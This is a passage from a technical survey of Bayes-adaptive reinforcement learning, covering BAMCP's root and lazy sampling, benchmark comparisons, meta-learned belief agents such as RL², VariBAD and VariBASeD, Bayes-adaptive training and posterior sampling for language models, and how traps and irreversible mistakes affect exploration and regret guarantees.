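Suppose θ, the unknown action's chance of success, is either 0.2 or 0.9, with equal probability. Of 1,000 simulations that try the action first, about 500 use each value. About 100 of those with θ = 0.2 succeed, as do about 450 of those with θ = 0.9. So about 550 simulations reach the node after a success, and 82% of them have θ = 0.9. Bayes' rule gives the same probability, 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), though the program never calculates a posterior at that node. If these simulations try the action again, about 425 of the 550 succeed, or 77%, which is also the correct prediction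 after one success.

The general proof is by induction on the length of the history. At the root, the models come from the current belief, so their distribution is correct. Now suppose it is correct at some node with history h, and consider what happens when simulations leave that node:

- The search chooses an action from the node's counts and averages, without looking at the model it has drawn. The simulations that take action a therefore have the same distribution of models as all those that reach the node.
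- A model M moves the simulation to next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, M). Among the simulations that arrive at s′, the share with model M is therefore proportional to its share at the previous node times P(s′ | s, a, M).
- This product is the prior probability of M times the probability of the new observation, which is Bayes' rule. The distribution is therefore also correct at the next node.

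Adding up the products over all models gives the average probability of s′ under the belief, so simulations also reach each next state with the same probability as in the Bayes-adaptive MDP. BAMCP's simulations therefore have the same distribution as those of a program that updates its belief at every node, and the existing convergence proof for UCT applies to both.

The first step of the induction is essential because a search that chose actions using the drawn θ would be planning for an agent that already knows θ. With a sure payment of 0.55, a uniform prior and two steps left, it would estimate a total of 1.3025, but the most an agent that doesn't know θ can expect is 1.108.

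Guez and colleagues took this method, called root sampling, from POMCP, a 2010 planner for POMDPs with known probabilities. With 10,000 simulations of 15 steps each, BAMCP draws 10,000 times from one belief, while a search that draws at every node would draw up to 150,000 times from many different beliefs.

### Drawing less and guessing better

BAMCP also draws only the parts of a model that a simulation needs. In a maze with 264 states, a complete model contains 264 distributions for each action, but a simulation of 50 steps uses at most 50 distributions in total. BAMCP draws each distribution when the simulation first needs it, then keeps it for the rest of that simulation. If the prior links several distributions, BAMCP conditions each new draw on the earlier ones. This "lazy sampling" made the program 35 times faster in the maze.

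The rollout policy matters most when there is time for only a few simulations. Random moves rarely reach a distant reward, so almost every simulation would return zero. BAMCP therefore guides its rollouts with action values estimated from the agent's real experience by Q-learning, a standard method that works without a model. In the tests, rollouts took the action with the highest estimate half the time and a random one otherwise. Always taking that action would steer the search toward what the agent already knows.

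Merging histories with the same counts greatly reduces the computation needed for exact enumeration, but it improved BAMCP only marginally. UCT tends to concentrate on one of several equivalent paths anyway, so merging them saves little work.

### Results on standard problems

Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with three other methods: BFS3, Kolter and Ng's bonus method, and SBOSS, which is Castro and Precup's version of BOSS. They limited planning time to between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds per step. The scores are total rewards.

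| Method | Two loops | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965 |
| SBOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671 |
| BFS3 | 382.2 | 66.0 | 10.4 | 241 |
| Kolter and Ng's bonus | 386.0 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 185 |

BAMCP scored highest on all four problems with the same value of c, while the other methods had their parameters tuned for each problem. The bonus method came close on the two smaller problems, but the differences were much larger in the 10 × 10 grid and in the maze, where the agent collects up to three flags and is rewarded only when it delivers them. Dearden and colleagues' value-of-information method had also done well in the maze, with a score of 818 published without timing information.

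The maze shows a weakness of searching with bounds. All rewards are zero until the agent has made a long series of correct moves. Unexplored branches keep high upper bounds until BFS3 has expanded the whole tree to that depth, so BFS3 continues to search them even after one pass has solved the maze. In BAMCP, a successful simulation immediately raises the averages along its path, so later simulations tend to follow it.

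With more planning time, BAMCP improved steadily. SBOSS got worse when it merged more models, because the merged model became too optimistic. The bonus method could not make use of the extra time.

### An infinite grid

The next test had infinitely many states and a prior that linked them. Each column i of an endless grid has an unknown number pᵢ, and each row j has an unknown number qⱼ. The cell where they meet contains a reward of 1 with probability pᵢqⱼ. The agent can move in any of the four directions and can collect each reward only once.

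In the main version, column numbers come from Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3, and row numbers come from Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 2/3. High numbers are rarer among columns, but following a column with p = 0.9 gives an average reward of 0.6 per new cell, while following a row with q = 0.9 gives only 0.3. A good agent should therefore look for the rare columns with high numbers.

Counting is not enough to update this belief, because an empty cell may have a poor row or a poor column, and evidence about one changes the belief about the other. BAMCP drew its models by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes a long series of small random changes to a model so that the results follow the posterior. It solved this inference problem only at the root, whereas BFS3 would have had to do so at every node. Lazy sampling was also necessary, because a complete model of an infinite grid has infinitely many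 numbers.

Guez and colleagues then gave the agent the wrong prior by swapping the distributions for rows and columns. In 50 random grids with five runs each, this agent earned less over 200 steps than one with the correct prior. The swap leaves the average share of cells with rewards at 2/9, so the agent was wrong only about where to look for rewards. It could correct its beliefs about rows and columns it had visited, but it started with the same wrong prior for each new one.

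The agent with the correct prior earned more reward when it had more time to plan. But nobody knows the Bayes-optimal policy for this grid, so the test cannot show how close BAMCP came to it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

BAMCP's values come within a chosen precision of the Bayes-optimal values as the number of simulations grows without limit, but the theorem doesn't bound the loss after a fixed number of simulations. UCT can choose poorly for a long time if the best plan lies in a part of the tree where most other plans earn little, because the average reward there is low at first and the search seldom returns. UCT's rule was also designed for bandits, where every play earns a real reward. Simulated rewards have no value, so a rule aimed only at finding the best action might suit planning better.

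BAMCP is also slow to choose between two actions of nearly equal value, as with the Beta(17, 19) arm, whose Gittins index is only slightly above the sure payment of 0.5. This is a minor problem because the wrong choice reduces the expected reward only slightly.

Nodes deep in the tree can be a greater problem. If only five of 10,000 simulations reach a node, five models represent the whole belief there. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) uses trained networks to generate new samples at each node, but it does so for POMDPs whose probabilities are known.

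Even one belief update per real step can be slow with a complicated prior, but a simple prior may leave out what the agent most needs to know. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested BAMCP on a navigation task with an independent prior for each state-action pair. BAMCP ran for about 2,300 seconds, and its path cost was about twice that of D*, a standard route planner. The independence is a property of the chosen prior, although the paper treats it as part of BAMCP. In the infinite grid, BAMCP used a prior that linked all the cells in a row or column.

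### Richer models

In *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), Guez, Silver and Dayan tested BAMCP on real data that did not come from its prior. The agent sees 22 attributes of a mushroom, such as its color and odor, and either eats it or moves on to the next. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gives −15, and moving on gives 0. About 52% of the mushrooms are edible, so eating one at random has an expected reward of −4.6. The agent has to accept some early losses to learn which kinds are safe.

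BAMCP's prior assumed that mushrooms fall into an unknown number of groups whose members have similar attributes. Although this was only a rough description of the data, BAMCP earned a positive total discounted reward over 150 steps without any initial labeled examples. Posterior sampling with the same prior did worse, even when both agents started with five or 15 labeled examples.

A second task shows why posterior sampling can explore too much. The agent faces a series of problems, each with three untried arms, and can skip any problem for a reward of 0. An arm is equally likely to give 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10, for an average of −0.8. If the problems have nothing in common, the agent learns nothing useful for later and should skip them all. But a sampled model has a 1 − (3/5)³, or 78%, chance of giving at least one of the three arms a positive reward, so posterior sampling usually plays. BAMCP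 played when the problems had enough in common for what it learned to improve later rewards, and skipped more of them when they did not.

As Strens had argued, posterior sampling can also waste time by changing direction if it draws a new model before every step. Suppose an agent stands ten steps from either end of a corridor, and a reward is equally likely to be at either end. An agent that draws a new model before every step takes 110 steps on average to reach the reward. The Bayes-optimal agent walks to one end and, if the reward is not there, back to the other, which takes 20 steps on average.

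These tasks were chosen to show where planning over beliefs matters. Guez and colleagues did not establish which other problems justify the extra computation, and noted that simple methods perform almost as well in some bandit problems.

### Branching on policies

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (Grover, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2020) made the tree deeper by branching less often. Its algorithm draws N models from the belief and solves each one. It simulates each resulting policy M times for K steps, updating the belief along the way, before it branches again. For T steps, this takes about (NM)^(T/K) simulated segments. With N = M = 4, K = 10 and T = 20, that is 256. Ordinary sparse sampling with four actions and four draws per action would need 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴.

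The reasoning is that a belief usually changes little over a few steps, so the agent loses little by keeping one policy for that long. The paper proves a bound on this loss, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.95 and K = 10, one of its terms is 24, but no policy can earn a total discounted reward above 20 when rewards are at most 1 per step.

Grover and colleagues chose each method's parameters in ten preliminary runs and then tested the methods in 100 new ones. In the maze, the better version of their algorithm scored 945, compared with 738 for BAMCP, and in the 10 × 10 grid it scored 50.9, compared with 37.1. But BAMCP had scored 965 in the maze in 2012, so its ranking there depends on the choice of parameters. Grover and colleagues also found that BAMCP's score could fall when they increased the number of simulations from 100,000 to a million. This is consistent with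 the convergence theorem, which concerns expected reward under the prior rather than reward in one particular maze.

### Explicit beliefs in later tree searches

BAMCP needs a limited number of actions and next states. With continuous states, two simulations almost never reach the same next state, so the tree would never grow past its first level. Programs therefore usually keep a short list of next states at each node and add to it slowly. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2024) shows that root sampling then fails. The search may reuse a listed next state that the current model would hardly ever produce, so the distribution of models at a node no longer follows Bayes' rule.

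The planner updates the belief at every node of the search tree. To limit the computation, it represents the belief as a list of weights, one for each of several neural networks trained to predict the environment from recorded data. After each transition, the planner multiplies each network's weight by the probability the network assigned to that transition. It also lowers the reward where the networks disagree, whereas an exploration bonus would raise it, because the agent cannot collect more data during training.

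On 12 simulated robot tasks, the method averaged 80.3, compared with 76.5 for the next-best method. On three tasks in simulated fusion reactor control, the average score was −71.0 without belief weights or search, −28.0 with the weights alone and −20.6 with both. Most of the improvement came from the belief weights, with a smaller gain from the tree search.

Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, returned to Dirichlet counts for tasks with several stages, such as visiting three places in order on a slippery 10 × 10 grid. Their version of BAMCP adds the agent's progress through the task to each hyperstate. After 75 training episodes, it completed the task 99.8% of the time, compared with 7.8% for ordinary BAMCP. This success depended on extra rewards for completing intermediate stages. Without them, the new version succeeded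 only 5.7% of the time after the same training. A model-free method needed 125 episodes to reach 99.5%.

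## 2016 to 2026: networks trained to carry the belief

BAMCP and the other tree searches need an explicit prior, a belief update after every real step and a new search before every action. This is hard when an agent sees camera images instead of numbered states. From 2016, researchers moved most of this work into an earlier training phase. They trained a neural network with a memory on many environments, until its memory served as the belief. After training, the network chooses each action with one quick calculation. Researchers call this approach meta-learning, or learning to learn.

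### Training on many environments

The network is recurrent, which means that it keeps a list of numbers, its memory, and recalculates them at every step from their old values and the latest state, action and reward. Its choice of action depends on the memory and the current state. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw an environment from a training distribution and reset the memory to a fixed starting value.
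2. Let the network act for a set number of steps. It sees states and rewards, but nothing tells it which environment it is in.
3. Add up the rewards.
4. After many such runs, adjust the network's weights to make the actions that led to high totals more likely.

The weights do not change during a run, so the network can store what it learns about the current environment only in its memory. After training, the weights stay fixed.

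### Why average reward is the Bayesian objective

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this procedure should produce a Bayesian agent. Let P(θ) be the probability of drawing environment θ in step 1, and let π be the network's rule for choosing actions from the history so far. Training tries to maximize

Σ P(θ) E[total reward | θ, π], where the sum is over environments θ.

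This is also the expected total reward of an agent whose prior is P(θ). The best rule that depends only on the history is therefore Bayes-optimal, with the training distribution as its prior.

Each training run uses one sampled environment. Ortega and colleagues note that this is root sampling, which BAMCP also uses. Because of this sampling, environments occur in the proportions given by Bayes' rule among runs with the same history. Training on reward therefore favors the actions that are best under the posterior, even though the network never calculates it.

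The argument assumes that the network can represent the best rule, that its memory can hold everything relevant about the past, and that training finds the optimum. The last assumption is demanding because a small advantage can be hard to detect. With two steps left and a sure payment of 0.55, trying the unknown action first and then adapting earns 1.108 on average, while taking the sure payment twice earns 1.100. Individual totals have a standard deviation of 0.65, so the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 24,000 runs.

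A network learns posterior sampling if it is trained to predict the choices of an expert that supplies the best action for each sampled environment. In the example, the expert would choose the unknown action whenever θ is above 0.55, so the network would learn to start with it 45% of the time. Ortega and colleagues consider this much easier than learning the Bayes-optimal policy, because the expert's choices are available from the start. The Bayes-optimal policy isn't known in advance, so training has to improve a policy while using it to collect data.

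### RL²

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used a slow reinforcement-learning method to train a network that then learns quickly. The network plays several episodes in the same environment, keeps its memory between them, and receives a flag when each one ends. Training maximizes the discounted reward over the whole series, so a poor first episode is acceptable if it improves the later ones.

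They first tested it on bandits whose success rates came from a uniform distribution. The table gives average total rewards over 1,000 bandits.

| Pulls | Arms | Mean model | Posterior sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

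RL² can slightly outscore the Gittins index because the index is optimal for discounted rewards with no limit on the number of pulls, and these bandits end after a fixed number. The indices used in the comparison were also approximate. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² scores well below the index. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the Gittins agent's choices, and it matched that agent's score. The network could therefore represent the better policy, but training on reward had not produced it.

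The next test used random MDPs with ten states, five actions and episodes of ten steps. After ten episodes, RL² had earned a total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for Kolter and Ng's bonus and 138.1 for posterior sampling. After 100 episodes, posterior sampling led RL² by 1,940 to 1,914. Duan and colleagues suggest that RL² did well in short series of episodes because it learned to stop exploring early, when there was too little time to learn the whole environment. Longer series made RL² harder to train.

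In the third test, the agent had to find a target in a random maze using only small color images, then find it again in a second episode. After training on 1,000 layouts, it reached the target in over 99% of new mazes of the same size. Its successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, so it was using what it had learned about the maze. However, it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again, which an agent with an exact belief would not do. The results also depended heavily on the network's random initial weights.

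### VariBAD

The memory of an RL² network is a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) trains part of the network specifically to represent a belief. It assumes that a short list of numbers, m, can describe how environments differ. The agent does not know m, so it keeps an approximate posterior q, a normal distribution with a mean and a variance for each number in m.

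Three networks work together:

- The encoder is a recurrent network that turns the history so far into the means and variances of q.
- The decoder predicts next states and rewards from a value of m, the current state and the action.
- The policy chooses an action from the current state and the means and variances of q.

The encoder and decoder learn by maximizing the following quantity at each step t:

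E[log p(τ | m)] − KL(q_t ‖ q_(t−1)).

τ is the whole series of states and rewards, including those after step t, and the expectation is over values of m drawn from q_t. The first term is high when the encoder's belief leads to good predictions. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new belief differs from the previous one and discourages the encoder from changing the belief without evidence.

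Suppose the belief about one of the numbers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the encoder changes these to 1 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.82, so the change improves the objective only if it raises the average log probability of the data by more than 0.82. An increase of 0.82 is like making the data about 2.3 times as probable.

VariBAD's decoder predicts the future as well as the past because a belief should cover places the agent has not visited. During training, the rest of the run provides the correct answers. The full objective adds the decoder's objective, summed over all steps and multiplied by a constant, to the expected reward. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues used the reward to train only the policy, which was faster and kept the two goals from interfering with each other. After training, the agent acts without the decoder or any search. Without the decoder and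 its objective, VariBAD would be essentially RL².

### How close the agents come to optimal search

Zintgraf and colleagues tested both methods on a problem small enough to solve exactly. A goal is hidden in a 5 × 5 grid, anywhere except near the starting corner. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for each step elsewhere. After 15 steps, it returns to the start. Training maximized the total reward over four such episodes, or 60 steps.

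The exact belief is simple. If 20 cells might contain the goal, each has probability 1/20, and finding one empty raises each of the others to 1/19. A Bayes-optimal agent sweeps through the possible cells efficiently. It also plans for its return to the start, so it leaves cells that lie on a shortest path from there for the second episode. An agent using posterior sampling picks one possible cell, takes the shortest route to it and then picks another, so it often crosses cells it has already checked.

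On average, the Bayes-optimal agent does as well from the second episode onward as an agent that was told where the goal is. VariBAD reaches that level in the third episode, and posterior sampling needs six episodes. In 20 training runs, VariBAD found the exact Bayes-optimal policy four times and RL² never did. Their other policies were close to it, but some of the cells they left to search in the second episode were not on a shortest path.

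The decoder also makes the belief partly readable. Zintgraf and colleagues used it to show the predicted chance of reward in each cell. The prediction fell to zero for cells the agent had visited, and once the agent found the goal, the variances in q dropped almost to zero.

On simulated robots, where nobody can calculate the optimal policy, both methods adapted within the first episode. In one task, a robot had to discover whether to run forward or backward. A competing method similar to posterior sampling sometimes ran the wrong way for the first two episodes because it kept one guess for a whole episode, though this method needed far less experience during training.

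### Comparing trained memories with exact posteriors

An agent can earn nearly the optimal reward without having anything like a belief. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, therefore looked inside trained networks. They used ten prediction tasks, such as forecasting flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and four two-armed bandits. In each, a few numbers summarize the exact posterior, and the optimal behavior is known.

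After the networks were trained on 20-step episodes, their predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and they earned almost the same bandit rewards as an agent using Gittins indices. Ten training runs with different starting weights all moved toward the same behavior.

To compare the network's memory with the exact agent's, Mikulik and colleagues trained a second network to translate the first network's memory into the counts of the exact posterior. When the exact agent continued from the translated counts, its outputs closely matched the original network's, so the memory contained the right counts in a usable form. The reverse translation, from counts into memory, sometimes gave clearly different outputs.

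Mikulik and colleagues think the reason is that the networks store more information than the task requires. An exact agent has the same counts after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may store the two sequences differently, and nothing in the training penalizes this.

Being able to read counts from a network's memory is weak evidence by itself, because in the bandits the translation often worked about as well for untrained networks. This is probably because a large random network tends to give every history a different memory. The translated counts also reproduce the trained network's behavior, which is stronger evidence.

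These tests are also much simpler than the problems that motivate the method. For two arms and 20 pulls, an exact planner needs values for only 8,855 sets of counts, while Mikulik and colleagues trained each bandit network for 100 million steps. Training is useful where enumeration is impossible, as in the image-based mazes, but nobody has an exact posterior for those problems to compare with the network's memory.

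### Outside the training distribution

Adding one to a count is the correct update after any history, but a trained network has learned its updates only from the histories that came up in training. Ortega and colleagues warn that its behavior on other histories depends on how well it generalizes, especially on runs longer than those it trained on. Mikulik's networks still did well at 30 steps. In the hidden-goal grid, RL² got worse after the fourth episode, where its training had ended, although the environment had not changed, while VariBAD's belief stayed stable.

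Zintgraf and colleagues write that in an unfamiliar environment, VariBAD's encoder is likely to produce a wrong belief, and its policy may act poorly on a belief that did not arise in training. They also note that VariBAD lacks the formal guarantees of some earlier methods. For instance, BAMCP's values approach the Bayes-optimal ones as the number of simulations grows, but more computing time after training does not improve a VariBAD agent.

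A network's prior is also harder to change, because it is built into the weights and a new one requires more training. With the polynomials of Poupart and colleagues, a planner can switch to a new prior by averaging the same functions over it.

Even a perfectly trained agent would have the limits of its training objective. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that agents trained on average reward ignore risk and act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew how uncertain they were. The paper's modified training methods made agents sensitive to both risk and unfamiliarity.

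### VariBASeD: adding a planner

de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, combined a learned belief with planning in an algorithm called VariBASeD, published in February 2026. Their argument concerns cost. Training a network on long histories is expensive, while looking a few steps further ahead before acting is relatively cheap. If planning produces better actions to learn from, the agent should need less training.

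The planner uses sequential Monte Carlo, which simulates many possible futures at once and repeatedly replaces poor ones with copies of good ones. At each simulated step, it does the following:

1. For each future, choose an action with the current policy and draw a reward and a next state from the learned model.
2. Update the belief in that future with the encoder.
3. Give each future a weight that increases with its reward and with the estimated value of its new state and belief.
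4. Draw a new set of futures in proportion to the weights.

If two futures differ only in their latest reward, 1 for the first and 0 for the second, their weights are in the ratio e to 1, so the first is chosen 73% of the time. The policy then learns to imitate the first actions of the surviving futures, which improves the next round of planning. Because step 2 updates the belief during planning, the planner can account for what the agent would learn. De Vries and colleagues say that a 2025 extension of VariBAD also added planning but kept the belief fixed during it.

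Weighting by reward makes lucky futures survive more often, so a network that learned its model from them would overestimate the probability of good outcomes. VariBASeD therefore applies the reward weights only to the policy. It also corrects for errors in the encoder's belief by checking how well sampled environments explain the latest simulated step.

The tests covered a small grid with unknown rewards and a search for the best point of an unknown function, with 30 training runs for each setting. On the grid, going from eight futures and one step of look-ahead to 32 futures and four steps clearly improved the results. On the function task, going from eight to 32 futures made results slightly worse. De Vries and colleagues suspect that the noise from using few futures helped the agent explore.

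The paper describes VariBASeD as more efficient than earlier methods in both data and running time, but the experiments do not show how much it saves. The only other method tested was a version of RL² that failed to learn either task, possibly because of poor tuning, as the paper acknowledges. The comparison between planning budgets is more informative. More planning gave better results on only one of the two tasks.

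### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

The largest system in this line is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, from 2023. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* treats RL² as the first landmark among learners with a memory and the Adaptive Agent as where that line led. Like RL², the Adaptive Agent trains on many tasks and adapts to a new one through its memory. It adds, among other things, distillation, in which one network learns from another, and an automated curriculum, which selects the training tasks.

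A curriculum complicates the Bayesian interpretation. If a program keeps changing how often each kind of task appears, the effective prior depends on the training history and is not explicitly specified. The agent may still adapt well, but it is harder to identify the prior under which its exploration would be optimal.

### Training language models to change course

A language model solving a math problem also acts under uncertainty. It can continue with one approach or switch to another, and models trained with reinforcement learning often write phrases such as "let's reconsider". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Markovian* that ordinary training gives a model no reason to reconsider. If each training problem has a known answer, the best policy is to produce that answer directly. When they limited a model's responses to 32 tokens (short pieces of text), it learned to state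 the answer without reasoning. Its accuracy on the training problems matched that of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did badly on new problems.

Their alternative, BARL, uses a Bayes-adaptive objective. For each training problem, the model writes five solutions, and each resulting answer becomes a hypothesis about which answer is correct. BARL values a step of reasoning by averaging its value under all the hypotheses, including the true answer. The weight of a hypothesis is proportional to

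(the model's current probability for that answer) × exp(−β × total prediction error).

An answer's prediction error compares the rewards observed so far with those expected if that answer were correct. Suppose β = 1, the model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.3, and their total errors are 1.0 and 0.1. Multiplying each probability by exp(−β × total error) gives 0.22 for A and 0.27 for B, so B overtakes A and training favors steps toward B.

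BARL showed the intended effect in a toy task where the model must write a given digit three times in a row within 29 steps, using only 0, 1 and 2. The target digit is 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. A model trained the ordinary way memorized 000 and 111 and failed the test, while one trained with BARL learned to move on to combinations it had not yet tried. But BARL's hypotheses already included 222, so part of its advantage came from a better prior.

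Zhang and colleagues also prove that an adaptive policy can earn exponentially more reward than a fixed one. In their example with four equally likely answers, a fixed policy succeeds a quarter of the time, while an adaptive one tries each answer until it finds the right one. This requires feedback after every attempt. A model gets no such feedback during a math test, so it has to rely on signs of error it learned to recognize in training.

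The gains on real math problems were much smaller. The table gives the average accuracy on four benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Reward for final answer | Added reward for progress | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

BARL leads the better of the other two methods by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The standard deviation over three training runs was between 0.1 and 0.4, so the lead on the last model is doubtful. In tests with the smallest model, the version trained with BARL needed up to 39% fewer tokens than the one trained with progress rewards and up to 50% fewer than the one trained on final answers alone. The untrained model reconsidered its work more often than the BARL model but was less accurate, so how often a model reconsiders its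 work is a poor measure of useful exploration.

### Posterior sampling in words

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, used a language model to carry out posterior sampling without changing its weights. One copy of the model keeps a written description of the agent's beliefs about the environment and how certain they are. A second copy reads this description and writes one hypothesis about the environment. A third acts as if that hypothesis were true until the episode ends, and the first copy then revises the description. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) recommends this three-part design as one of its templates.

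Anyone can read such a belief, but the model may not sample from it correctly. If one arm has belief Beta(2, 1) and another Beta(1, 1), for example, exact posterior sampling should choose the second a third of the time. In a test with five arms, one succeeding 60% of the time and the others 40%, GPT-4o kept the counts correctly but often wrote hypotheses that favored whichever arm had succeeded most. Raising its temperature to 1.2, which makes its output more random, made it explore more. It then had less regret over 100 steps than exact posterior sampling, although the average covered only 20 trials.

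RiverSwim was harder, even with three states instead of six. GPT-4o could not keep track of the transition counts, and its regret kept growing at a steady rate. With o1-mini, a stronger reasoning model, the agent did about as well as exact posterior sampling. Reflexion, an agent that writes itself advice after each episode, stopped trying to swim upstream and took the small reward. On a longer river, planning failed even with o1-mini. GPT-4o and o1-mini are both from 2024, and the improvement from the first to the second suggests that newer models could manage larger problems.

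The written belief is most useful where no table of counts would work. In a simulated customer-service task, the agent had 20 turns to ask questions or suggest fixes. When GPT-4o wrote its own list of possible causes, the true one was sometimes missing, and the agent did about as well as its competitors. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included the true cause, without identifying it, the agent did far better than its competitors.

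The agent also beat its competitors at guessing a three-digit code within eight attempts and at Wordle, where the player has six attempts to find a five-letter word. In Wordle, its belief covered only the hidden word, which determines everything else about the game. Early on, Reflexion mostly gave itself general advice to try new letters, and its advice became specific only when little uncertainty was left. Even with the stronger DeepSeek-R1 model, the best competitor did not do significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o.

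Posterior sampling still has the same main weakness when it is carried out in natural language. Suppose the hidden word must be FIGHT, LIGHT, MIGHT, NIGHT or SIGHT. An agent that always guesses a word that could be correct needs three attempts on average. In this version of the game, guesses need not be real words, so a Bayes-optimal agent could enter FLMNS, see which of those letters the hidden word contains and finish on the second attempt.

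## Mistakes that cannot be undone

A trap is a state, or set of states, from which an agent cannot return to where it could earn high reward. For example, a rover that drives into a crater may never get out. Traps change how an agent should explore, but most of the field's standard tests don't contain any. In the chain, the loops and RiverSwim, an agent can always get back to where it was, so a mistake only loses time. Similarly, a wasted guess in Wordle uses up one attempt, and the next game starts afresh.

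### The job and the lever

Suppose a job gives a guaranteed reward of 1 per step, worth 20 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. There is also an untried lever. With probability q, it gives a reward of 2 per step forever, worth 40, and otherwise it gives nothing.

If the agent can undo a bad result at the next step, the problem is the earlier choice between two machine settings with the rewards doubled. Pulling is worth 19 + 21q, so the agent should pull when q is above 1/21, or about 0.048. If a bad result is permanent, pulling is worth 40q, and the agent should pull only when q is above 1/2. The threshold rises with the time the agent is stuck after a bad result, reaching 0.29 for ten steps and 0.48 for 50.

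A Bayes-optimal agent finds these thresholds without a separate rule about danger. Its plan includes the branch in which the lever turns out to be bad, along with everything the agent could still do there. That branch is worth 19 if the agent can go back to work and 0 if it can't.

The cheaper methods choose the same way in both cases. The table shows the expected total reward when q = 0.05.

| Method | Bad result undone at the next step | Bad result permanent |
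|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal plan | 20.05 | 20 |
| Mean model | 20 | 20 |
| Posterior sampling, new draw every step | 20.03 | 10.77 |
| Large bonus for the first pull | 20.05 | 2 |

As with the machine, an agent that plans using the mean model pulls only if q is above 1/2. This rule happens to be right when the result is permanent, because the agent has no later choices that the information could improve.

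Posterior sampling ignores the difference because the lever is either definitely good or definitely bad in each model it draws. The agent pulls the lever if it is good in the drawn model and otherwise stays at work, and what happens after a bad pull doesn't affect that decision. The agent learns nothing about the lever while it works, so each draw has the same 5% chance of making it pull. Within 50 independent draws, it pulls with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92, and 95% of those pulls are bad.

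The gap between 20 and 40q is 18, so a bonus above 18 makes the agent pull immediately, even if the result is permanent. The bonuses that Kolter and Ng need for their guarantee can easily exceed 18.

A Bayes-optimal agent can still act unsafely. At q = 0.6 the permanent lever is worth 24, so the agent pulls it despite a 40% chance of earning nothing ever again.

### Why guarantees assume restarts or a way back

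*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow at least linearly with time. Kosoy's example has two possible environments. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state that gives no reward forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, so every algorithm has linearly growing regret in at least one of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

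A prior doesn't solve it. If both environments are equally likely, the Bayes-optimal agent also guesses, and it is wrong half the time.

Any regret bound that grows more slowly than time therefore requires an assumption that excludes this situation. Osband and colleagues assume that the environment restarts after each episode, so a bad pull of the lever loses at most one episode's reward.

*Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2017) does not rely on restarts, but it requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. Its bound is proportional to the environment's diameter, which is the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart when the agent takes the best route. A single trap makes the diameter infinite and the bound useless.

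Another solution is to use a weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, which an agent meets if the value of its policy approaches the best value achievable from wherever it is now. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike et al., 2016) proves that posterior sampling meets a version of this standard in any countable class of environments that includes the true one. But an agent in a trap also meets it, because no policy does better from there. The paper's proof that regret grows more slowly than time requires a further assumption, recoverability, which roughly means that the effect of a past mistake fades.

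*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret, because it discounts future rewards. Suppose the agent can leave the job, which pays 1 per step, for an offer that pays 3 per step for ten steps and then nothing forever. At a discount factor of 0.95, the offer is worth 24.1 and the job 20, so an optimal discounted agent takes the offer. After 1,000 steps it has earned 30 instead of 1,000.

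### Trying everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) make a general argument from this weakness. They consider agents guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning any environment whose probabilities a program can calculate as precisely as needed. Such an environment need not be an MDP, and its rules may depend on everything that has happened so far.

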